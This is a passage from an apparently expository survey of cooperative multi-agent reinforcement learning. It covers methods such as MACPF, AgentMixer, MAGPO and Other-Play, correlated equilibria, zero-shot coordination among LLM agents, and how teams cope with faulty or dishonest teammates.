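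The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds a good counterpart. MACPF's independent value for a joint action is a weighted sum of one value per agent. Suppose the data contain both clean exits equally often, plus a few of each collision. By symmetry, the closest fit gives both doors the same value for each robot, so each independent policy chooses between the doors with equal probability. If one clean exit becomes more common in the data, the fit favours it, so chance imbalances during training can break the tie.

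Wang and colleagues' tests suggest that such ties are not a serious problem in practice. In a game with two agents, four actions each and two optimal joint actions, the independent policies found an optimum in all five runs. MAPPO and QMIX never found one, and FOP, which MACPF extends, found one in two runs. On StarCraft, MACPF matched or beat the best of four other methods on 16 of 18 maps, counting results within one standard deviation as equal. On the four maps where both were tested, the independent policies won about as often as the dependent ones throughout training. A version trained without the dependent policy did worse on all four, which is good evidence that correlation during training helped. These agents saw only part of the state, so the theorem doesn't explain why the independent policies kept up.

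### AgentMixer

A joint policy that sees more than the individual agents can teach them to behave badly. *AgentMixer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls this asymmetric learning failure. In its example, two agents have to cross a bridge with two passages. Each passage fits two small agents or one large one, and the agents' sizes change between episodes. A teacher that sees both sizes sends two small agents through the shorter passage together. An agent that can't see the other's size may copy this and get stuck beside a large teammate. The agents would do better to ignore the teacher and always use different passages.

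The cause is averaging. Li and colleagues show that the best imitation of the teacher, given what an agent knows, is

π(a | b) = Σ P(s | b) · π_teacher(a | s), with the sum over all states s,

where b is what the agent can infer from its history. The agent averages over states that it can't tell apart, even if the teacher's actions suit only one of them. Distillation is sure to give the agents an optimal policy if they can reproduce the teacher exactly from their own histories, which is often impossible.

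AgentMixer therefore adjusts the joint policy to suit the agents while both are learning. A network called the policy modifier produces the joint policy from the full state and all the individual policies. Some of its layers mix information across agents and others process each agent's information separately, so the agents don't need to choose actions one after another.

A consistency condition ties the two levels together. The most likely joint action must consist of each agent's own most likely action. For continuous actions, the joint policy is a normal distribution:

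π(a | s) = N((μ₁(h₁), …, μₙ(hₙ)), σ²(s)).

Each agent's mean action comes from its individual policy, which depends only on its history hᵢ. The modifier can use the full state, but it sets only the spread σ², so it changes how widely the agents explore and not their mean actions. Unless σ² includes covariances, which the formula doesn't show, the agents' deviations from those means are independent given the state and histories. The joint policy then uses the full state without being correlated in the strict sense.

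For discrete actions, the modifier adds an offset to each action's score. A large enough offset can change which action is most likely, so the formula alone doesn't enforce the condition.

Even when the condition holds, it covers only the most likely actions. Suppose the joint policy chooses (left, right) 60 per cent of the time and (right, left) 40 per cent. The condition is satisfied if robot 1 goes left with probability 0.6 and robot 2 goes right with probability 0.6. The robots never collide if both always take their most likely door, but if they sample independently, they leave without colliding only 52 per cent of the time.

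Li and colleagues prove that the separate policies form an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing the actions assigned to it. However, they define ε as the shortfall from the best joint policy and do not bound it, so the result gives little information about how good the policies are.

The clearest evidence comes from a simulated four-legged robot in which each agent observes only its own part of the body. Agents that learned by simply imitating a fully informed policy did well in training but poorly when they had to act alone. AgentMixer did well in both, while the other methods, including MAT, learned nothing useful.

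AgentMixer had the highest or joint highest win rate on five of six StarCraft maps with randomised units. It won 66 to 71 per cent of the five-a-side games, compared with 48 to 51 per cent for MAPPO. These gains probably don't come from solving the information problem, because MAPPO did no better with the full state than with local observations when Li and colleagues tested it on the same kind of maps. Training AgentMixer took about 1.7 times as long as training MAPPO with five agents and 2.5 times as long with ten.

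### MAGPO

Multi-agent guided policy optimisation, or MAGPO, limits how far the teacher's policy can move from its students' policies. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (Yueheng Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) motivates the method with an example in which three agents must choose numbers that add up to 10. The first agent picks 3 or 4 at random, the second picks 3, and the third sees both choices and picks the number that brings the total to 10. This always works when the agents choose in turn. When they choose independently using copies of the same policies, they succeed only half the time, even though every agent sees the full state.

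MAGPO has an autoregressive guide μ, which can use central information, and a learner π, which is a product policy. In its theoretical form, training repeats four steps:

1. The guide controls the team and collects data.
2. The guide improves by raising the probability of joint actions with high values, so that μ(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(η · Q(s, a)), where η is the step size.
3. The learner moves to the product policy π′ with the lowest KL(π′ ‖ μ).
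4. The guide resets to the learner's new policy.

Li and colleagues prove that the learner's expected return never falls. The old policy π is itself one of the options in step 3, so the new policy must be at least as close to the guide. Rearranging that comparison gives

E[Q under π′] − E[Q under π] ≥ KL(π′ ‖ π)/η.

The right-hand side can't be negative, so the new policy is at least as good in every state. The proof assumes that policies are tables, every agent sees the full state and each step is exact.

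Learning can stall even if the return never falls. Suppose the two robots at the doors start by tossing coins and η is 1. The guide raises the chance of a clean exit from 50 to 73 per cent, but the closest product policy is still a pair of coin tosses, so the learner doesn't improve. This happens whenever η is 2 or less. If the robots already have a slight bias towards different doors, each round at η = 1 roughly doubles it. MAGPO can therefore find a clean exit, but like ordinary gradient learning, it needs something to break the tie.

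The practical version replaces the reset with a limit δ. Training discourages the guide from giving any action a probability more than δ times the learner's, or less than 1/δ times. If δ is 1.25 and robot 2's learner gives each door a probability of 0.5, the guide should give the free door at most 0.6, because the other door should keep at least 0.4. The limit matters because the practical learner copies the guide's response to whatever earlier actions appear in the data. Without it, robot 2 would copy "right" in half the cases and "left" in the other half, which brings back the averaging problem. The learner also trains directly on reward.

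The researchers tested MAGPO on 43 tasks in six environments, with ten runs per task. The tasks were 15 in a robot warehouse, ten StarCraft-style battles, seven foraging tasks, four wiring puzzles, three navigation tasks and four versions of the sum game. The guide was Sable, a sequence model similar to MAT. MAGPO did better than every other method with separate execution on 32 tasks, and better than every other method, including centrally executed ones, on 20. Some of the 32 are near-ties, and at the two decimal places reported, MAGPO was strictly ahead of the other methods with separate execution on 27, including all 15 warehouse tasks.

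| Task | MAGPO | Plain distillation | MAPPO | Sable, run centrally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum game, 3 agents, targets up to 30 | 153.1 | 112.0 | 156.4 | 153.7 |
| Sum game, 5 agents, targets up to 80 | 157.6 | 19.6 | 142.5 | 48.4 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 31.0 | 14.4 | 26.3 | 43.6 |
| Medium warehouse, 4 robots, hard | 8.5 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |

In the sum game, agents earn 2 points for a correct total, but only 1 if an opponent guesses the first agent's number, so unpredictable play helps. The three-agent version shows most clearly that copying can lower performance, because Sable scored about as well as MAGPO while the students distilled from Sable scored far lower. With five agents, Sable itself did badly, so plain distillation also had a poor teacher. In the tiny warehouse, Sable's large lead over MAGPO suggests that acting separately hurt performance.

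The best δ depends on the task. In the sum game with five agents, a tight limit worked better because the guide otherwise learned behaviour that separate agents couldn't reproduce. In the medium warehouse, it slowed learning. On a task where MAT outperformed Sable, MAGPO also did better with MAT as its guide.

### Coordinating at test time

Agents can also keep some correlation after training without telling each other their choices. In *Cooperative Policy Agreement*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues distil an autoregressive policy into separate policies that use a shared random signal, or key, to pick the same joint action. Agents whose clocks agree can generate the key from the current time. In Aloha, with deterministic policies, the separate agents scored 73 to 75, close to the autoregressive policy's 74 to 76, while the best earlier method scored about 49. The method needs every agent to see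 the full state, because agents that see different states may pick different joint actions for the same key.

Agents can't learn from a shared key about a change that none of them has noticed. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that teams should have a way to receive such information while they run, and call the lack of one the recoverability gap. They propose a coordinator that sees the state of the whole team and occasionally sends each agent a role or goal, while the agents choose their own actions in between. They call this centralised training with mixed execution. Industrial robot fleets already work in a similar way, with a central system assigning orders and routes while each robot handles its own movement.

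The first argument uses a game in which N identical agents choose among N lanes. An agent alone in a lane adds 1 point to the team's score, and each agent in a shared lane subtracts c points. If all agents must follow the same policy, the only equilibrium is to choose a lane uniformly at random. Each agent then collides with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which is 50 per cent for two agents and approaches 63 per cent in large teams. With c = 1, a large team averages about −0.26 points per agent, while a coordinator that assigns each agent a different lane achieves 1 point per agent.

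This is weak evidence that teams need a coordinator after training. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that identity numbers solve this game, as they do the XOR game.

Their second game addresses that objection. Four agents play for 200 steps, and the correct assignment of agents to lanes changes every 25 steps. The coordinator sees the correct assignment but the agents don't. Teams with a coordinator did better at every tested update interval, though they took longer to recover from a change when the interval was longer. However, the coordinator's advantage comes from passing on information that the agents need and can't get elsewhere, since the best assignment is fixed once the state is known. The experiment doesn't show how often real teams face changes that they can't detect themselves.

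There are also practical arguments against a coordinator:

- If agents affect each other little, or conditions stay much the same, separate policies may be enough. Lee and colleagues accept this and don't want to replace them everywhere.
- Agents can learn to exchange messages, and some hierarchical methods already have a central manager. Lee and colleagues reply that these methods rarely treat the source, content and timing of the signals as part of the problem. They count a method whose central module assigns roles as an example of their proposal, so the disagreement is partly about definitions.
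- A coordinator adds delay and a new point of failure. Agents can keep following their last instructions if it stops, but in one test the team's score then fell from 670 to 432. Lee and colleagues generally assume that the coordinator is trustworthy and offer no protection against false instructions.

The case for a coordinator is strongest when the operator already monitors the whole team and conditions change in ways that individual agents can't see. Better training with MACPF, AgentMixer or MAGPO can't make up for what the agents can't see, because that information arrives only after training ends.

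### What agents still expect of each other

With separate policies, agents don't need to trust a teammate's message, but they still rely on their teammates to act as expected. Robot 2 goes right because robot 1 went left in training. In the table, robot 1 normally goes left, and robot 2 either always goes right or takes whichever door robot 1 doesn't announce. The table shows how often the robots collide in each case when something goes wrong.

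| Problem | Robot 2 always goes right | Robot 2 uses the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| One announcement in ten names the wrong door | 0% | 10% |
| Robot 1 goes right one time in ten and announces it correctly | 10% | 0% |
| A replacement for robot 1 always goes right and announces it correctly | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, both robots may be following good policies from different training runs. Robot 2 has no input that would reveal the mismatch before they collide.

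The bridge example has the same weakness. Always using different passages is safe for agents that can't see each other's size, but only while both keep to their own passage. The consistency condition in AgentMixer and the limit δ in MAGPO help agents learn policies they can follow separately, but neither is a check on whether the other agents are still following theirs. In the main experiments on MACPF, AgentMixer and MAGPO, agents played with the teammates they had trained with, so the scores don't show how well an agent would do with a teammate that behaves differently.

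## Rationality, shared goals and shared conventions

An agent that depends on a teammate usually assumes that the teammate is rational, wants what the team wants and follows the same convention. Papers often treat these as one assumption. For example, Wen and colleagues write in their GR2 paper that if all agents in a fully cooperative game play optimally, they receive the maximum reward. The two doors are a counterexample, because the robots can each follow a different optimal plan and collide.

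Each assumption can fail while the other two hold. Suppose robot 2 has learned to go right because robot 1 goes left, and then one of these robots replaces robot 1:

- A clumsy ally wants both robots to get out and knows that it should go left. But its training ended too early, and it still picks the right door one time in ten.
- An inspector never makes mistakes and knows the usual arrangement, but its owner rewards it for examining the right door, whether or not anyone gets out.
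- A stranger never makes mistakes and wants both robots to get out, but it trained with a partner that always went left, so it goes right.

Robot 2 should keep going right with the clumsy ally, since they seldom collide, and switch to the left door with the others. The inspector and the stranger behave identically, but the stranger only has to learn the local convention, while the inspector already knows it and would need a different reward.

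### Reasoning a limited number of steps

Game theorists often describe limited rationality with level-k reasoning, and the standard example is the Keynes beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to half the average wins.

1. Level-0 players pick at random, so their average is about 50.
2. Level-1 players expect everyone else to be at level 0, so they pick 25.
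3. Level-2 players expect everyone else to be at level 1, so they pick 12.5.

Each further level of reasoning halves the number, and the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. But Wen and colleagues cite experiments in which most people chose numbers between 13 and 25. In a large group whose average is 20, a player who picks 10 beats one who picks 0. Picking 0 is a good choice only for a player who expects everyone else to reason all the way to 0.

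GR2, which stands for generalized recursive reasoning, extends PR2 to any number of levels. In the version called GR2-L, an agent at level k assumes that the others are at level k − 1. A level-2 agent imagines a random action of its own, predicts how the others would respond to it, and then responds to that prediction:

π₂(aᵢ | s) = Σ π(aᵢ | s, a₋ᵢ) · ρ(a₋ᵢ | s, bᵢ) · π₀(bᵢ | s), with the sum over all a₋ᵢ and bᵢ,

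where bᵢ is the imagined action and π₀ gives every action the same probability.

In a second version, GR2-M, each agent assumes that the others are spread over all the lower levels. Level j gets a weight of λʲ/j!, the shape of a Poisson distribution with mean λ. With λ = 1.5, the value in Wen and colleagues' experiments, a level-3 agent expects about 28 per cent of the others to be at level 0, 41 per cent at level 1 and 31 per cent at level 2. In a large beauty contest, players who reasoned this way would pick 25 at level 1, 17.5 at level 2 and about 14.8 at level 3. All three numbers are in the range that most people chose, whereas a level-3 player in the simpler version would pick 6.25.

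Wen and colleagues prove that the game formed by these levels of reasoning has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent makes the best choice given its beliefs, which follow from the policies by Bayes' rule. The theorem doesn't cover how well the agents score in this equilibrium.

Their other main theorem concerns learning in two-player, two-action games whose equilibrium requires both players to randomise. Ordinary gradient learners circle such an equilibrium without reaching it. If each player anticipates the other's next update, the circles shrink and the players converge. However, the proof only covers games in which the players' interests conflict. For each player, let u be the sum of its payoffs when both players choose the same-numbered action, minus the sum of its other two payoffs. The proof requires u₁ · u₂ to be negative. Players with a shared reward have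 u₁ = u₂, so the product can't be negative, and the theorem doesn't apply to any fully cooperative game.

In the experiments, agents played beauty contests with different targets against agents using the same algorithm. The table shows the numbers they settled on.

| Target | Players | Equilibrium | GR2-L, level 3 | GR2-L, level 1 | PR2 | Independent learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × average | 2 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 18.6 |
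| 0.7 × average | 10 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 9.8 | 30.2 |
| 1.1 × average | 10 | 100 | 99.0 | 92.2 | 64.0 | 52.2 |

GR2 came much closer to the equilibrium than the other methods, though most of the gain came at level 1, and at level 4 learning became too noisy to converge. These results measure closeness to the equilibrium, but the method was motivated by the fact that people don't play the equilibrium. An agent that models limited rationality should be able to do well against partners who don't reach it.

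Wen and colleagues paired GR2 agents with six other algorithms in the two-player contest. GR2-M did best, which they attribute to its guessing the right equilibrium. But the reward in this contest depends on the distance from the target, so the best reply to a partner who picks 10 is about 5.4, not the equilibrium choice of 0. The result is therefore weak evidence that GR2-M adjusts to less sophisticated partners. The cooperative navigation task provides better evidence, because GR2 agents also outscored the older methods there when paired with partners trained by other algorithms.

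GR2 drops the assumption that all agents reason equally far ahead, but it still assumes shared goals because it keeps PR2's optimistic teammate model, which predicts that the others will act in the agent's interest. It also assumes that every agent above level 0 responds sensibly to what it expects. The clumsy ally doesn't fit this assumption, because it chooses wrongly one time in ten even though it knows exactly what robot 2 will do. A mixture of levels could imitate it, since a robot that chooses at random 20 per cent of the time makes mistakes equally often. However, the designer sets λ in advance, so the agent can't estimate how reliable a particular partner is.

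### Recommendations that agents have a reason to follow

If agents have different goals, a correlated joint policy will only work if each agent has a reason to do its part. The economist Robert Aumann captured this in 1974 with the idea of a correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a joint action from a distribution π and privately tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent expects to gain by disobeying while the others obey:

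Σ π(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0, with the sum over all a₋ᵢ.

This must hold for every agent i, every action aᵢ that the mediator might recommend and every alternative bᵢ, where rᵢ is agent i's own reward. A correlated joint policy doesn't have to meet this condition. Methods such as the Multi-Agent Transformer assume that the agents will carry out the actions the joint policy selects.

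The game of Chicken shows the difference. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or yield. The first number in each cell is driver 1's payoff.

| | Driver 2 dares | Driver 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 dares** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Driver 1 yields** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

A policy that always has both drivers yield would give them 6 each, but either driver could get 7 by daring instead. Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability one third. Each driver's expected payoff is (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5, and neither gains by disobeying:

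- A driver told to dare knows that the other will yield. Daring pays 7 and yielding pays 6.
- A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to dare or yield. Yielding pays (2 + 6)/2 = 4 on average, and daring pays (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5.

Without a mediator, in the best equilibrium that treats the drivers alike, each yields with probability two thirds and gets an expected payoff of about 4.67.

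All of this depends on the other driver obeying the mediator. If the other driver always dares, driver 1 gets a payoff of 0 one third of the time and 2 the rest of the time by obeying, or 1.33 on average. It would get 2 by always yielding. If driver 1 isn't sure whether the other driver obeys or always dares, obeying is better than always yielding only if the chance that the other driver always dares is below one third.

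A driver with the payoffs in the table has no reason to dare every time against a partner who obeys the mediator, since that gives an expected payoff of 4.67 instead of 5. But suppose driver 2 has a stronger car and gets 3 from a crash instead of 0. Daring is then better for driver 2 whatever driver 1 does, so a rational driver 2 ignores the mediator. A correlated equilibrium therefore doesn't require agents to share a goal, but the mediator has to know each agent's goal.

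The condition matters less when all agents share a reward. Any joint policy with the best possible score is a correlated equilibrium, because no change by any agent could raise the score. Lee and colleagues, who propose a coordinator for teams after training, point out that these conditions are about strategic disobedience and don't apply to a team with a single objective. Meeting them also doesn't ensure a good result for the team. In the climbing game, both agents choosing B is a correlated equilibrium that scores 7, although they could score 11.

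AgentMixer's guarantee is weak for a similar reason. In Li and colleagues' result, ε is the team's shortfall from the best possible score. With a shared reward, no agent could gain more than that by disobeying, so every joint policy meets the condition. Even two robots that always collide meet it, with ε = 1. The proof also assumes that all agents share one reward, so the guarantee doesn't cover a teammate with another goal.

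### Computing and learning correlated equilibria

In correlated Q-learning, which Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall proposed in 2003, each agent keeps Q-values for joint actions. In each state, the algorithm treats the agents' Q-values as the payoffs of a one-step game, finds a correlated equilibrium of that game and uses its value to update the Q-values.

A game can have many correlated equilibria, so the agents also need a rule for choosing one, and the choice of rule is itself a convention. In Chicken, the rule "maximise the total payoff" leads to a signal that has both drivers yield half the time and splits the other half between the two outcomes where only one driver dares. Each driver's average payoff is then 5.25. If each driver instead chooses the equilibrium it likes best, both dare and both get 0.

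*Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) shows that finding the best correlated equilibrium is harder in games with many steps. The best recommendations may depend on everything that has happened so far, because agents can reward or punish one another for past behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, two players can cooperate or defect, and the game ends as soon as either defects. With a discount factor of two thirds, both players can have reason to cooperate for ever. But if the game has a known last step, defecting is best at that step, which removes the reason to cooperate at the step before, and so on back to the start.

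Gan and Majumdar's algorithm finds recommendations whose value is within ε of the best equilibrium's, but the agents may gain up to δ by disobeying. Gan and Majumdar prove that without this allowance, even roughly approximating the best equilibrium is NP-hard. The running time grows with a power of 1/(εδ(1 − γ))ⁿ⁺¹, where n is the number of agents. If ε and δ are both 0.1 and γ is 0.9, this quantity is 10⁹ for two agents and 10¹⁸ for five.

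A coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to learn than a correlated equilibrium. In the coarse version, each agent decides whether to obey before it hears its recommendation, so it may receive one it would rather ignore. With only two actions per agent, as in Chicken, the two definitions coincide. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) presents an algorithm for which the most any agent could gain by refusing to obey shrinks at a rate of log T/T over T rounds. The best earlier rate was (log T)⁵/T. Ignoring constants, the gain after a million rounds is about 0.00001 at the new rate and 0.5 at the old one. The result holds for self-play, in which all the agents run the same algorithm.

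Agents that learn separately may still need to share something when they act. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (Huang, Mu and Chen, 2026) studies games where an agent's reward depends only on its own action and a total or average of the others' actions, such as the demand for electricity. The agents learn without communicating, and the bound on the number of training episodes doesn't grow with the number of agents. But to play the resulting equilibrium, they need a shared random seed so that they all pick policies from the same past episode.

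### The lever game

Two rational agents with the same goal can still fail to coordinate because they learned different conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the other gives 0.9.

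Agents trained together settle on one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1, and they score 1 every time. These nine levers differ only in their labels, so another pair may settle on a different one. When agents from separate pairs meet, they match one time in nine on average, for an expected score of 0.11. They would do much better if both chose the lever that gives a reward of 0.9, but training for the highest team reward never leads them to it.

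More levels of reasoning don't help here. A level-0 partner pulls each lever with probability 0.1, so for a level-1 agent each of the nine levers has an expected payoff of 0.1 and the odd one has 0.09. The level-1 agent picks one of the nine arbitrarily, and a level-2 agent copies that choice. Two agents that reason this way separately will usually choose different levers.

Hu and colleagues' solution, Other-Play, uses the symmetries of the game. A symmetry φ is a way of relabelling states, observations and actions that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. During training, each agent plays with a partner whose policy has been relabelled at random:

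maximise E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))], averaged over all symmetries φ,

where J is the team's expected return. If both policies choose lever 3, the relabelled partner may pull any of the nine equal levers, so the average score is 0.11. The lever that pays 0.9 has no equal, so relabelling never changes it and the agents score 0.9.

Other-Play gives up a little reward with a familiar partner for a much better result with a stranger, but only if the game has a safe option. With only two interchangeable doors, a robot trained with Other-Play still collides with a stranger half the time. If the robots could also slow down and leave one after the other for a score of 0.8, Other-Play would train them to do that.

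### Testing agents with strangers

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, in which players give one another hints about their cards. They trained 12 agents with each method and paired agents from different runs, a test called cross-play. The symmetries were the ways of swapping the five card colours. Some agents also had the auxiliary task of predicting whether each of their own cards was playable.

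| Training method | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The standard agents were nearly perfect with their own partners but almost useless with other agents' partners. In one pair, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second card". In this game, avoiding such private codes hardly changed the agents' scores with their training partners.

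The improvement also appeared in games with people. Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with an agent trained with Other-Play and the auxiliary task, and one with a strong standard agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first agent and 9.15 with the second. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. Because it was also trained with the auxiliary task, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from Other-Play.

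Other-Play can still leave agents with incompatible conventions when several policies are equally good under its objective, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) show in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.9 at once, another gives 0.45 now and 0.45 a step later, and there is no discounting. The levers give the same total reward but aren't interchangeable, so one agent may learn to use the first and another agent the second. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this kind of tie may explain the gap of more than eight points between the two scores for Other-Play without the auxiliary task.

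They prove that a shared tie-breaking rule solves the problem as Hu and colleagues defined it, but they acknowledge that an arbitrary rule is exactly the kind of private convention that Other-Play was meant to avoid.

Other-Play also assumes that the stranger uses Other-Play. An agent that chooses the 0.9 lever scores 0 with a partner that learned to pull one of the others, less than the 0.11 it would average by guessing among them. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) accordingly distinguishes cross-play between runs of one algorithm from cross-play between different algorithms.

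Agents trained with the same algorithm may coordinate well even if their developers implement it differently. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) varied details such as the network type and learning schedule to create 22 versions of Other-Play for the card game Yokai. They discarded 11 versions that performed poorly even with their own partners. The remaining agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, not a meaningful difference. This is encouraging, but one team made all the versions and tested them on only one game.

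Other methods don't need a list of symmetries, which can be hard to find. Hu and colleagues had tried level-k reasoning in Hanabi, but their agents never averaged more than 2.5 points in cross-play. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) got competitive results by training all the levels at the same time. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes off-belief learning as starting with an agent that interprets past actions only by their literal content, then letting later levels read more into them.

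Agents can also settle on a choice during the game. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), separately trained agents have to pick the same card without sending messages. Other-Play gives them no way to choose among interchangeable cards, but these agents can see what their partner is attending to and use that to agree on one. This requires a partner whose attention is visible and who responds in the same way.

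### Language models and private conventions

Language models have general knowledge that might help them find a common convention in a game. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 points if Bob is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which loses no points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either of them can also end the game for a small reward.

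Removing the wall guarantees 5 points. If Bob always guesses, signalling with the light is better only when he has a more than 75 per cent chance of reading it correctly. Two strangers have no basis for that much confidence, because "on" could mean either animal.

Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that the choice of signal was arbitrary but then decided that "on" would usually mean the cat. GPT-5.2, playing as Bob, called it natural for "on" to mean the dog. Both were trying to earn the shared reward, and either convention would have worked if both had used it.

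Playing with a copy didn't solve the problem for most models. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical model, it removed the wall about 5 per cent of the time, down from 75 per cent. It switched on the light no matter which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. More capable models weren't reliably better. The small model Qwen3-14B found the safe strategy, but the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2.

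Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models the same written principles for coordinating with strangers. The models consistently removed the wall and scored 5. Like Other-Play, this works only if the developers of every agent agree in advance to adopt the same principles.

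## When a teammate is faulty or dishonest

A teammate can share the team's goal, know its conventions and still fail to do its part, for example because a motor sticks, a message arrives garbled or an outsider takes over the controls. The harm depends partly on the trust gap, which is the difference between the reliability a policy assumes of a teammate and the teammate's true reliability. In the risky and safe example, PR2 predicted that a teammate would help 98 per cent of the time, but the teammate helped 30 per cent of the time, so the trust gap was 0.68.

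Agents that train in a simulator without faults learn to act as if their teammates were perfectly reliable, even though most policies don't explicitly predict this. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes malfunctions as critical in practice but little studied in theory.

The gap can also be negative. If an agent learned to ignore a teammate's messages when they were often false, it will lose reward if it keeps ignoring them after they become accurate.

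### Two ways to harm a team

A bad teammate always affects the others through the state. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) describes how a failed agent's actions change what the healthy agents observe next, so that their policies respond to a history that would not have occurred in a working team. For example, robot 2 may have learned that the right door is free whenever robot 1 stands near the left one. If robot 1 is there because its steering has failed, robot 2 may still head for the right door just as robot 1 swerves into it.

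One agent's failure can spread to its teammates even if the agents never communicate, and this spread can make the source hard to find. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) starts from the idea that a failure typically begins in one agent and spreads through learned coordination, and warns that the first agent to look unstable may not be the one that failed.

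The other route is through the actions or messages that agents use as inputs, and it exists only in teams with conditional policies. A false report can do harm even if its sender otherwise behaves perfectly, as with the wrong door announcements described earlier.

A faulty sensor can cause harm by both routes. With separate policies, the agent with the faulty sensor acts wrongly, which affects the others through the state. In the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), the encoder also passes the false reading directly to every other agent.

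### When a report is worth following

The two-door game shows when it helps to condition on a teammate's report. Suppose robot 1 plans to go left but instead goes right with probability d. It reports which door it has chosen, and the report is wrong with probability q, whether or not robot 1 has kept to the plan. Robot 2 can always go right, or it can take whichever door robot 1 doesn't report.

| Robot 1's behaviour | Probability | Robot 2 always goes right | Robot 2 follows reports |
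|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the plan, correct report | (1 − d)(1 − q) | Clean exit | Clean exit |
| Keeps to the plan, false report | (1 − d)q | Clean exit | Collision |
| Departs from the plan, correct report | d(1 − q) | Collision | Clean exit |
| Departs from the plan, false report | dq | Collision | Collision |

Adding up the clean exits gives the fixed policy an expected score of 1 − d and the policy that follows reports an expected score of 1 − q. Following reports helps exactly when q is below d. If robot 1 departs from its plan 10 per cent of the time and 5 per cent of its reports are wrong, following them raises the score from 0.90 to 0.95. If it departs only 1 per cent of the time, following reports with the same error rate lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.95.

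Robot 2 can't do better by weighing the report against the plan, as long as d and q are both below one half. When robot 1 reports going left, robot 2 should go right under either policy. The choice matters only when robot 1 reports going right. With d = 0.1 and q = 0.05, such a report is true in 9.5 per cent of all games and false in 4.5 per cent, so it is correct about 68 per cent of the time and robot 2 should act on it. If q were higher than d, most reports of a departure would be false alarms.

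If robot 2 knows that its teammate always lies, the teammate's reports are as useful as truthful ones, because robot 2 can take the reported door instead of the other one. Reports that are right half the time carry no information.

A hostile teammate can adapt to robot 2's policy instead of making errors at a fixed rate. If it knows that robot 2 always goes right, it can go right too, and if it knows that robot 2 follows reports, it can lie. The highest expected score robot 2 can guarantee is one half, which it gets by tossing a coin. If an attacker can change only the messages, it can make robot 2 collide every time when robot 2 follows reports, but it can't affect a policy of always going right. If the attacker controls robot 1's movements but the reports remain accurate, always going right fails every time and following reports never fails.

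The harm from errors also depends on when they happen. Suppose a team makes 100 decisions and loses 1 point for a collision in any of the first 99, but 100 points for a collision in the last. With random departures at d = 0.1, the fixed policy loses 19.9 points on average. A dishonest teammate that sends a single false report, at the last decision, has an error rate of only 0.01, but a policy that follows its reports loses 100 points. Mguni and colleagues account for this in training by causing faults in the states where they affect performance most.

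### How InfoPG uses tentative actions

Konan, Seraj and Gombolay (2022), in *Iterated Reasoning with Mutual Information in Cooperative and Byzantine Decentralized Teaming*, introduced InfoPG, in which agents tell one another what they intend to do before they act. Each agent has its own reward, trains its own policy and communicates only with its neighbours. An encoding policy chooses a tentative action, or guess, based on the agent's observation, and a communicative policy revises it. At every step:

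1. Each agent makes a first guess from its own observation.
2. Neighbours exchange their guesses, in the form of vectors that describe a distribution over actions.
3. Each agent uses its own last guess and those of its neighbours to make a new guess.
4. The agents repeat the exchange and revision for k rounds in total, then all carry out their latest guesses at the same time.

The rounds play the same role as the levels of reasoning in GR2, except that agents receive their neighbours' guesses instead of predicting them. Konan and colleagues found that more rounds improved performance in two tasks with several interacting agents but made little difference in a two-player version of Pong.

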